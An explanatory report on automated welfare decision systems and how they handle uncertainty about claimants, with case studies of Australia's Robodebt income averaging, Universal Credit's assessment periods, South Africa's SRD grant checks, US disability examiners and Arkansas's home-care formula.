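# Efficiency and tolerance for uncertainty in automated public decisions about vulnerable people

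## What these systems decide and what counts as uncertainty

Governments decide millions of times a year who receives a pension, a rent subsidy, a home carer or help with food. Software now makes many of these decisions, or produces a result that an official only confirms. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person, using fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model. That person is a claimant, someone who applies for or receives a public benefit or service.

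Some of these decisions settle whether a claimant is eligible, and others set the amount. A housing office with fewer flats than applicants needs an order of priority, and a fraud unit has to choose which files to investigate. An agency may also impose a sanction, such as a cut in payments after a missed appointment. Many claimants have irregular earnings, lost papers or needs that the forms don't cover, so the facts behind all five kinds of decision are often in doubt.

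### Three kinds of system

The oldest systems apply fixed rules. Programmers turn the law into if-then statements, and the computer applies them to each file. The computer system for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, calculates a monthly payment this way from housing costs, children and the earnings that employers report to the tax authority. Well, Currie and Stewart (2023) point out in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare* that staff could in theory do the same sums by hand.

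Such rules work poorly for questions like how vulnerable a homeless person is or how long someone will stay out of work, so agencies use statistical scores instead. Many American cities use a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to match homeless people to housing. Australia sorts jobseekers into bands with a formula built by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome from recorded characteristics. Some scores are short checklists that anyone can inspect, while others come from machine learning and are much harder to explain, even for the staff who use them.

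A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. It can process a claimant's letter or a doctor's report, which a rule-based system cannot use until someone enters the information into a form. Agencies have been wary of such tools. *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney, 2023) reports that Australia's disability insurance agency built an earlier chatbot, Nadia, to handle part of its case management, but stopped after the pilot because a single wrong decision could upend a client's life.

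Where the rule came from also matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguish software that applies rules people have already written, software that learns to copy officials' past judgments, and software that finds new rules by looking for patterns in data that predict an outcome. A legislature can debate a written rule before it takes effect, but no one knows what pattern there is to debate until the software finds it.

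Any of these systems can decide alone or advise staff, but the label "advisory" means little without knowing how far staff can depart from the system's result. Australian caseworkers have little scope to change the band that the jobseeker formula assigns, Carney reports, while caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia stay in control and treat the score as help. Systems with fixed rules can also leave staff discretion, which here means an official's lawful freedom to judge a case on its circumstances. Well and colleagues found that officials kept broad discretion when using ALLEGRO, the software behind Germany's basic unemployment benefit. An override occurs when a staff member replaces the system's result with a different one.

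### Five sources of uncertainty

A decision is uncertain when the person or program making it lacks something that the right answer depends on. This can happen in at least five ways, which need different remedies. For example, a phone call may produce a missing payslip, but it won't settle what a vague word in a statute means.

- Missing facts. Dutch officials who awarded student grants sometimes had to estimate the income of parents who ran small shops and kept no adequate accounts, as Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, recount.
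- Conflicting accounts. An employer reports one wage to the British tax authority and the claimant's payslip shows another. Universal Credit pays on the employer's figure, and the claimant waits weeks for a correction, according to Well and colleagues.
- Changing circumstances. A cleaner has four shifts a week on the day of the application and two by the day of the first payment. The form was accurate when the cleaner signed it.
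- Vague legal standards. The size of a Dutch grant could depend on whether a student's parents were "unwilling to pay". An official might know everything about the family and still be unsure whether the phrase fitted.
- Needs outside the categories. An assessor working out whether an ill person should get a state-funded caregiver recorded that the person had no foot problems. The person was an amputee.

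Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the last example to show how brittle automated rules can be. It differs from the others because the amputee's form was complete and the answer was, in a sense, true. Software can detect a missing payslip, but no check for missing or inconsistent data would have caught this problem. A human reader might have caught it, if there had been a place to write it down.

### Two errors, and who can absorb them

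Uncertainty leads to two kinds of error. A wrongful denial is refusing, cutting or stopping support for someone entitled to it. A wrongful payment is giving support to someone not entitled to it, or giving too much.

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 households and gets one payment wrong by $300 in a month. If it overpaid, it has lost a trivial share of its budget, which it can spread over every other case and over many years, and it can often recover the money from later payments. If it wrongly refused the $300, a household with no savings has no way to spread the loss, so the rent goes unpaid or the food runs out. Back pay six months later restores the money but doesn't undo an eviction.

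Wrongful payments still do harm. Small errors across a national programme add up to billions, some of which could have gone to other claimants, and voters who believe the money is misspent may stop supporting the programme. Overpaid claimants can suffer too, since an agency that finds the error later may demand back money they have already spent. (Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government went further and claimed debts it had calculated unlawfully.) A policy of paying whenever in doubt would therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

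### What agencies count as efficiency

Agencies mostly judge efficiency by cost per case, processing time, payment accuracy and consistency. Most of the cost is staff. Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system in 2013 that replaced around 400 employees who had reviewed claims, Well and colleagues report. Consistency means that similar cases get similar results. Australia's disability insurance agency sought this when it proposed to replace caseworkers' evaluations with standard scores and to match each person to one of 400 template budgets. The plan was also meant to cut staff costs and processing time. Critics called it robo-planning, and the government shelved it in July 2021.

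The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid in the United States, has unusually explicit targets. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *Federal Fiscal Year 2025 Quality Control Review Findings* gives the state's goals as a payment error rate of 6% or lower, an error rate of 1% on denials and similar actions, and 95% of applications processed on time.

These targets carry very different weight. The payment error rate combines overpayments and underpayments. USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department that oversees SNAP, announced in June that the national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Under a new law, states with rates at or above 6% must cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. But the rate covers only households that received benefits. APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026),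 a guide from the association of state human services agencies, lists application denials, delays and faulty notices among the things the rate leaves out.

Denials have a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, which also covers terminations and suspensions of benefits. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts the national rate for fiscal 2024 at 43.81%, with South Dakota at 7.07% and Georgia at 82.30%. USDA explains that the rate also counts procedural faults, such as an unclear letter sent with a correct refusal, so it does not show how many households were wrongly refused. According to CLASP (2023), an American anti-poverty organisation, the department also puts no dollar figure on what those households should have received. Payment errors, by contrast, are measured in dollars and carry a penalty.

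This gives states a reason to refuse doubtful cases. Paying a household with confusing earnings could raise the payment error rate, but a refused household is not counted in that rate, even if the refusal was wrong.

### Where the discretion went

Before computers, front-line staff dealt with most of this uncertainty. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of how they did so. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines and shortcuts, which in Lipsky's view effectively become the policy. More rules don't necessarily change this; welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only enforce them selectively.

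Lipsky doubted that anyone could remove discretion from such work. Many situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and some call for a response to the particular person. The public wants agencies to be impartial but also compassionate in special circumstances, so reformers alternately limit and restore discretion over the decades. More recent evidence is consistent with this, though it doesn't come from public benefits. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Respondents preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios, mainly for judgment and context, but they valued automation for its efficiency and apparent objectivity.

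Lipsky documented a case in which staff used discretion meant for hard cases to help applicants they favoured. In 1968 Boston's housing authority tried to racially integrate its projects by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Some staff wanted to protect their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, so they told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing.

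Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers gradually took over decisions about Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head refused help to a student he had seen arrive by car. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later the applicants entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear.

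Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Their main claim is that discretion moved to the system's designers, who choose definitions, fill in vague terms and decide which databases to connect. In the student grant system, designers translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's mistake affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just the people whose cases a prejudiced official handles.

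The old system had its own faults, and there is some evidence that automation improved on it. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research by Groothuis and Svensson from 2000, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, an early example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. But a lawful decision can still ignore relevant circumstances. Under the Dutch speeding law of 1990, for example, the prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine for a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis call this digital rigidity and propose hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm doesn't cover.

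### When it pays to settle a rule in advance

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content is decided before people act, from standards, whose content is decided afterwards, when someone judges the case. "Income below $1,500 a month" is a rule, and "in serious need" is a standard. A good rule takes more work at the start, while a standard takes more work each time someone applies it, so the case for a rule is stronger when the same kind of decision is made often.

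In simplified form, let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, n the number of cases and c the saving per case from not having to judge each one afresh. Let e be the additional harm per case, on average, from situations the rule gets wrong and a competent official would have got right. The rule is worth having when

n × (c − e) > F.

If officials are biased or careless, e can be negative, which strengthens the argument for a rule. Automation raises c, because applying a rule to one more file costs almost nothing. It does little to improve decisions in rare cases. A programme may handle a million claims, only two of which involve a particular combination of illness, family and work. Nobody finds it worthwhile to write a rule for that combination, so the general rule applies by default.

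Australia's disability pension moved from a standard towards a rule in the 1990s. Officials had assessed whether each applicant was 85% incapacitated for work. Under the new test, they considered people with the applicant's class of impairment in general and required a minimum score from a table. Carney reports that this and related changes significantly reduced the number of people found eligible. The reduction alone doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused.

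The formula also doesn't show that the agency pays F and collects most of c, while claimants bear much of e. Claimants also take on a good deal of work that the agency no longer does. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide this load into learning costs (finding out what exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort of forms and documents) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of dealing with the state). Such burdens can keep eligible people out of a programme. Well and colleagues, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's research, report that when Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants who had trouble enrolling could ring a hotline but could no longer visit a caseworker, and enrolment fell sharply. An agency's cost per case can fall even when enrolment drops like this.

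Tolerating uncertainty sometimes makes a system less efficient. A caseworker who spends an hour tracing an employer has an hour less for other claimants, and a wrongful payment loses money. In other cases strictness saves nothing overall, because the claimant has to trace the employer instead, or goes without the payment. The question for each part of a system, from the data it takes in to the appeal against its result, is when tolerating uncertainty reduces efficiency and when strictness only shifts work or losses to claimants.

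## Turning a person's circumstances into data

A benefit formula uses numbers, so a claimant's circumstances have to be turned into numbers first. Uncertainty often disappears at this point. A waiter who earned between $200 and $600 last week, depending on tips still to come, has to put one figure in the "income" box. If the waiter writes 400, every official who opens the file later will see 400, with no sign that it was a guess.

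An agency can also take the figure from someone else's records instead of asking the claimant. Data matching means comparing the records that different organisations hold about the same person. It catches earnings that claimants forget to report or hide, and it costs far less than an interview. But the matched record is often only a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the fact that the legal test depends on, such as bank deposits in place of income. It may cover the wrong dates, include money that should not count or be more than a year old. Australia, Britain and South Africa all ran benefit systems on records with such faults, and all three governments were taken to court.

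### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only what employers had declared for the year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, reconstructed the process, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the main passages. The steps were:

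1. The Department of Human Services obtained each recipient's annual income, as declared by employers, from the tax office.
2. A program compared this figure with the earnings the recipient had reported to the department.
3. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
4. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or accepted the tax office's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period under review. This is income averaging.
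5. Where the averaged amount exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

The department could then deduct the money from current benefits, seize tax refunds or send in debt collectors. The first stage covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the government later added five more years.

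Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched their earnings. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure themselves, sometimes with records from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep.

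Officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that averaging was the best available evidence and was used only where people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. An agency needs some way to proceed when a recipient doesn't respond, but averaging assumes steady earnings, and a lack of response is no evidence of them. The department also had other evidence, since recipients had reported their earnings while on benefit. According to a whistleblower quoted in the commission's report, staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

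### Why averaging invents debts

Suppose a benefit pays 500 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 100, so it reaches zero when a person earns 1,100. A seasonal worker earns 2,600 in each of 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16, and claims the benefit only in those 16.

| | 10 fortnights with work | 16 fortnights without | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | 2,600 | 0 | 26,000 |
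| Benefit correctly paid per fortnight | 0 | 500 | 8,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | 1,000 | 1,000 | 26,000 |
| Benefit "due" on the average, for fortnights claimed | not claimed | 50 | 800 |

At earnings of 1,000, the formula gives 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50. The agency paid 8,000 and now calculates that it should have paid 800, so it demands 7,200, even though the worker reported everything correctly and received exactly what the law allowed.

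The false debt arises because the benefit formula is not a straight line. Once earnings pass 1,100 the benefit is zero, so the last 1,500 of each 2,600 pay packet makes no difference to entitlement. Averaging moves that money into the fortnights with no earnings, where it cancels most of the benefit. If someone's earnings always stay between 100 and 1,100, averaging over the fortnights on benefit gives the correct total. A person who alternates between 400 and 800, for example, is due 350 and then 150, the same total as for two fortnights at 600. In general, the benefit due on average income is guaranteed to equal the average benefit due only if the formula is a straight line over the whole range of incomes.

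Averaging a person's annual income can give the wrong result even when their wages were steady, if they claimed benefits for only part of the year. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. The department spread her wages over the whole year, including the months when she was studying.

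An annual total can't show whether a person owes a debt. In the example, 26,000 is consistent with no debt if the worker earned everything outside the claim, and with a debt of 8,000 if the worker secretly earned 1,625 in every fortnight on benefit. The file should have recorded the debt as "between 0 and 8,000". Averaging produced a single figure within that range without regard to when the person actually worked.

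This matters because very few recipients had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the commission, reported in The Conversation that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Since 1980 governments had amended the law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, so uneven earnings were partly an intended result of the policy.

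The department had a warning from its own pilot. The commission's report concludes that if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

### What Robodebt saved and what it cost

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The New Daily (2023) puts the actual savings at about $406 million and the costs at about $941 million, before any class action payout. Money magazine puts the costs to government agencies at $971 million. The government also refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

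The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that how the department assessed income would not change. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and briefings to the minister in 2016 left out staff concerns. Officials in two departments later deceived the Ombudsman. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and found that none of these deaths led to a review of the whole scheme.

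These findings weaken any claim that Robodebt was just a programming error. A simpler program could have done the same damage, and so could clerks with calculators, though more slowly. Automation added volume, since the projected savings depended on having almost no staff involved.

Compensation has taken years. Under a 2021 class action settlement, the government paid about $112 million, and Money magazine reports that 54% of recipients got less than $300. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the commission uncovered new evidence of official misconduct. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works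 out at an average of $3,800 each. The first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

### Two paydays in one month

Robodebt treated uneven incomes as steady. Universal Credit managed the opposite mistake and treated some steady incomes as uneven.

Universal Credit assesses earnings over fixed monthly periods, counted from the date of the claim, and includes whatever pay arrives in each period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. She applied on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. If 31 December fell on a Sunday, her December pay would arrive on Friday the 29th, in the same period as her November pay, and the next period would contain no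 pay.

The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) explains why this didn't even out. Parents such as Johnson can earn up to a set amount, called a work allowance, before their benefit starts to fall. The April 2020 allowance was £292, and each pound earned above it reduced the benefit by 63p. With one payday in each of two months, Johnson would lose about £113 of benefit a month, or £227 in total. With both paydays in the first month, she would lose about £411 that month and nothing the next. The £184 difference is 63% of the second month's allowance, which went unused because she had no earnings that month. She also had to pay regular bills from a benefit that varied from month to month, and claimants in this position ran up overdraft fees and interest on short-term loans.

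The government's defence was that it had to automate the calculation of millions of awards each month, which requires clear inputs. The date pay arrives is clear, but deciding which month a payment "really" belongs to would require someone to evaluate each case. This defence has considerable merit. The fixed month is the kind of rule Kaplow favoured for frequent decisions, and it works for most people whose payday falls in the middle of their assessment period.

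The Divisional Court ruled against the government in January 2019. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Unlawful and nonsensical* (2019), the ruling could affect tens of thousands of working households, and the court held that an IT bill of hundreds of millions of pounds could not justify acting unlawfully. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on a different ground, holding that the government's refusal to solve this specific problem was irrational, which claimants very rarely succeed in proving. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes the remedy Lady Justice Rose had in mind, which was to treat two monthly payments in one period as a sign that the employer had paid early and move the second payment to the next period. She noted that the department had already refined the system many times "without fatally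 upsetting the computer".

The regulations already let officials set aside a tax report that was wrong or missing, but this didn't help Johnson because her employer's reports were accurate. The reports would have passed any test for bad data, as would the form that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems.

### Bank deposits and old databases

In South Africa, the problem was which money the system counted and from how long ago. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and pays R370 a month to adults of working age. Applicants must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as not receiving income or financial support, with a threshold of R624 a month. The social security agency, SASSA, tests this with two proxies. It checks government databases for the applicant's name and asks banks how much money reached the applicant's account.

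The databases cover tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register, and many entries are old. Tax records could lag by 18 months and employers did not always update the unemployment records, according to Brenton van Vrede, SASSA's head of grant operations, in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* by May (2026), an investigation for the campaign group Open Secrets. He admits that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". A 2021 estimate by South African researchers put the false rejection rate at 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The researchers inferred this from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, not from checking individual cases. On appeal, the organisations challenging the rules cited a similar figure of 33%, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* by Roberts (2026).

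SASSA brought in the banks to get fresher information. Every month, each bank adds up the previous month's deposits into an applicant's account and reports whether they exceed R624. Buhle Sibya lost her grant in January 2023 after such a check. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Van Vrede told Open Secrets that the chance of error was small, because the program simply sums the deposits. The program probably adds correctly, but the total can still misstate a person's income because it includes loans, gifts and money held for relatives.

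In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled on the system in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He defined income as money received regularly from employment, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that the recipient has a legal right to receive. He also declared both the database checks and the bank checks unconstitutional. Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and waste, but concluded that the government was using these checks to keep eligible people out and save money.

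The National Treasury disputed this. It argued that no other method could prove income as reliably, that an improved appeal process could correct mistakes, and that without a means test the grant would go to people who didn't need it. It also warned that leaving irregular payments out of "income" could cost up to R60 billion a year, for a grant with a 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion. Twala called the government's cost calculations highly speculative. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the extra recipients are wrongly refused now and how many have real support from their families.

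Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar who works for an organisation involved in the appeal, attributes the fall to the updated digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 and made online application compulsory, so the fall can't be attributed to the bank and database checks alone.

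The government appealed, which suspended Twala's orders. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as he had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that three months later the court had not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant under the disputed rules. SASSA's contracts with six banks also extend the checks, run once every six months, to other grants, including those for children, disabled people and the elderly.

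### Keeping the doubt in the file

A better-designed intake could have kept much of this uncertainty visible, most simply by letting a field hold "unknown". Under Universal Credit's regulations, by contrast, if the tax authority sends no report on a job, the claimant's earnings from it count as nil unless an official decides otherwise. This gives the claimant a larger award at first, but if the employer merely reported late, the agency may want the money back. With "unknown" in the field, the test "is income below the threshold?" has three possible results: yes, no and can't tell. Programmers then have to write a third branch for every rule that uses the field, and staff have to resolve the cases that end up there. The claimant's rent falls due in the meantime, so the agency still has to decide what to pay.

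A range keeps more information. Under the invented benefit above, someone who earned between 0 and 80 is due 500 whatever the exact figure, and someone who earned between 1,200 and 2,000 is due nothing. In both cases the agency can decide at once, without asking for the payslip. Someone who earned between 300 and 700 is due anything from 400 down to 200, so the payslip matters. Because the benefit never rises as earnings rise, the program only has to run the formula at the two ends of the range. This makes ranges one of the few forms of tolerance that can save work. But the law has to allow a decision without an exact income, and where the range is wide the agency must either investigate or pay a provisional amount and correct it later, which may leave the claimant with a debt.

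Recording the source and date of each value takes little storage, though adding the fields to an old system may be expensive. A SASSA official could then see that an "employed" entry was 18 months old and that the applicant had since declared that they had no job. The agency could also set an expiry date, for example by ignoring employment records more than three months old unless someone confirms them. Some applicants who do have jobs would then pass the check. Dates and sources also reveal conflicts between records, which someone has to resolve. South Africa's 2022 regulations avoided that work by letting the bank's figure override the databases, which made the system quicker but did not establish that the deposits were income.

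The most expensive choice is to check every matched record with the claimant, the employer or the original source before using it to refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit. Australia did roughly this before Robodebt, when officers reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year's data. At that rate, the 866,857 discrepancies in Robodebt's first stage would have taken about 43 years to review. But the commission's report suggests that those 20,000 reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money. An agency that must confirm each debt has a reason to start with the largest and most likely ones. If a check costs $200, it is worthwhile for a suspected debt of $5,000 even if only one suspicion in ten proves correct, since the expected recovery is $500. At the same odds, it isn't worthwhile for a suspected debt of $300, so the agency has to let some real overpayments go.

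This would be much harder in South Africa. In March 2023, 14 million people applied for the grant and SASSA approved 8.3 million. If staff spent ten minutes confirming each of the other 5.7 million decisions, the work would take 950,000 hours a month, or about 6,000 full-time employees. Van Vrede says the agency lacks the staff even to assess applications in person. SASSA would need fewer staff if it confirmed only the cases that depend on an unusual deposit. The bank's program could compare several months of deposits, and SASSA could ask applicants about a single payment of R1,000 while still automatically refusing those who receive similar sums every month. Some applicants would falsely describe wages as a loan, and SASSA would pay some of them. Under this system, SASSA would also have asked Buhle Sibya about the R1,000 before stopping her grant.

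## Scoring need with a standard formula

Someone has to judge how many hours of help a person needs to get washed, fed and into bed, because an agency can't check this against a document as it can check income against a payslip. People judge differently, so many agencies use a standard assessment, in which an assessor asks every claimant the same questions and a formula turns the answers into a decision or a level of support.

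### How much depends on who decides

Some of the best evidence of inconsistency comes from Social Security Disability Insurance, an American programme that pays people whose impairments prevent them from earning more than a set amount. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied 2.2 million first decisions that about 8,700 examiners made in 2005 and 2006. Comparing examiners is usually difficult, because one who seems strict may have healthier applicants. Here, a computer program assigned nearly every new case to the next available examiner in the office, and the researchers could adjust for the main exceptions, such as terminal illness.

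The average examiner approved 36% of applications. The approval rate was 17% for examiners at the 1st percentile and 64% for those at the 99th. The standard deviation was 10 percentage points, and it fell to 6 after the researchers adjusted for differences in the cases, so differences between applicants explained some of the variation, but much of it remained.

Their model of an examiner is simple:

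perceived severity = true severity + a,

where a is the examiner's habitual leniency, positive for some and negative for others. The examiner approves the application if perceived severity passes a threshold. Applicants far from the threshold get the same answer from everyone, while for those close to it the answer depends on a. Maestas and colleagues estimate that 60% of first decisions could have gone the other way with a different examiner in the same office. Many applicants who lost at first won on appeal or reapplied, so the first examiner affected the final outcome for only 23%.

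Even the 23% is easy to misread, because it includes everyone for whom at least one examiner, however extreme, would have changed the result. Most examiners are close to the average, and if the average examiner in each office had decided every case, only about 2% of applicants would have had a different outcome. A different decision also isn't necessarily a wrong one. But the method compares examiners' averages, so it doesn't detect when an examiner treats two similar applicants differently.

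The applicants in the 23% were more often young, poorly paid or mentally ill. Without benefits, their employment rate two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher on average. The difference was about 50 points for those with the mildest impairments and zero for those with the most severe. Lenient examiners therefore sometimes gave benefits to people who could have worked, and strict ones sometimes left people with neither benefits nor a job.

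Agencies can reduce such differences without a formula. From 2010 the Social Security Administration gave the judges who hear disability appeals new training and software for comparing their decisions with those of other judges. It also reviewed the past cases of judges with extreme approval rates. *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) reports that between 2007 and 2015 the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of judges' approval rates narrowed by 4 percentage points, while the median rate fell from 65% to 45%. The researchers attribute 28–36% of the overall decline to new judges, training and related policies, and leave open whether the programme became better at picking out the people who needed it. Because judges can become more consistent while also becoming much stricter, consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

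### From answers to a level of support

Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Calculated Need*, took apart the formulas that four American states and Washington, DC, use to decide who can receive care at home under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Applicants must need the level of care that a nursing home or similar institution provides, but each state defines that level for itself. All five start from the same questionnaire, written by interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. The process works like this:

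1. An assessor visits and works through more than 250 questions on matters such as bathing, memory, falls and diagnoses.
2. The assessor codes each answer. For dressing, 0 means fully independent and 6 means fully dependent, judged by the most help the person needed in the past three days.
3. The formula takes some of the answers and ignores the rest. New Jersey uses 12 and Nebraska about 70.
4. In Mississippi, Missouri and Washington, DC, the formula adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off. In New Jersey and Nebraska it checks whether the answers match one of several profiles, such as needing help with at least three daily activities.
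5. The result is a yes or no. Other formulas, including the one Arkansas used, put the person in a group that comes with a number of hours of care.

Osman and colleagues applied all five formulas to one Missouri resident's answers. This person was incontinent, had severe pain, heart failure and a past stroke, and needed a lot of help with housework but only a little with dressing. The person qualified in Nebraska and in Mississippi, where they scored 87.5 points against a cut-off of 50. They did not qualify in Missouri (9 points against a cut-off of 18), Washington (7 against 9) or New Jersey.

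The assessors can't have caused these differences, because the coded answers were identical. Osman and colleagues conclude that the formulas are political and budgetary tools rather than measures of need. The comparison does show that states choose very different limits and present them as technical results. But the answers may still contain information about need, and a state with a fixed budget has to set a limit somewhere. States can also change their limits. According to the National Health Law Program, legal aid groups sued Nebraska in May 2026 over a new assessment system that they say cuts home care for many people.

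Agencies often defend these assessments with studies of reliability and validity. An assessment is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A 2008 study across 12 countries found substantial agreement between assessors who used the interRAI questions. But someone whose pain comes and goes may have had three good days before the visit, so two assessors could both write 0 and miss the problem. Such studies also test only the questionnaire and not the scoring formula, which officials and contractors write separately. Osman and colleagues found that most evaluations of these formulas looked only at how many people qualified.

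### Arkansas's home-care formula

Until 2016, a nurse in Arkansas visited each disabled person on the state's attendant care programme and decided how many hours of help to allow. State officials said this invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of bias. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one called ARChoices. The federal government had approved the merger on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to set hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

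Nurses still visited and now asked 286 questions, but a formula set the hours of care. Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of the questions affected the result. Like a flowchart, the formula used the answers to sort each person into a group with a fixed allowance of hours. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one of a few questions meant dozens fewer hours a month.

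Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours a week, the maximum. Her condition hadn't changed, but in 2016 the new system gave her 32. When she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden woman of 90 with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours to 35. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), 47% of participants lost hours. Officials said a substantial share of people gained hours, but recipients complained that the state could not produce figures for either group.

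These cuts had at least two causes, because the formula set only the proportions between groups and the state chose the actual hours. If the group with the greatest need is due three times as much care as the group with the least, the state can allow 45 hours and 15, or 30 and 10. The second option gives everyone a third less care than the first, even if the formula ranks every claimant perfectly.

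The other cause was faulty software. Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, sued in federal court in 2016. During the trial Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the formula, worked through Jacobs's answers and put Jacobs in a different group than the software had. The contractor had installed a version that left out diabetes, which Fries later reported had reduced the allowance of about 19% of beneficiaries. He told Lecher that this was a "very, very marginal call" rather than an error, since New York uses the same version. In his report, however, he wrote that the more common version was a slightly better match for Arkansas. The contractor had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, a mistake it admitted, and this produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours.

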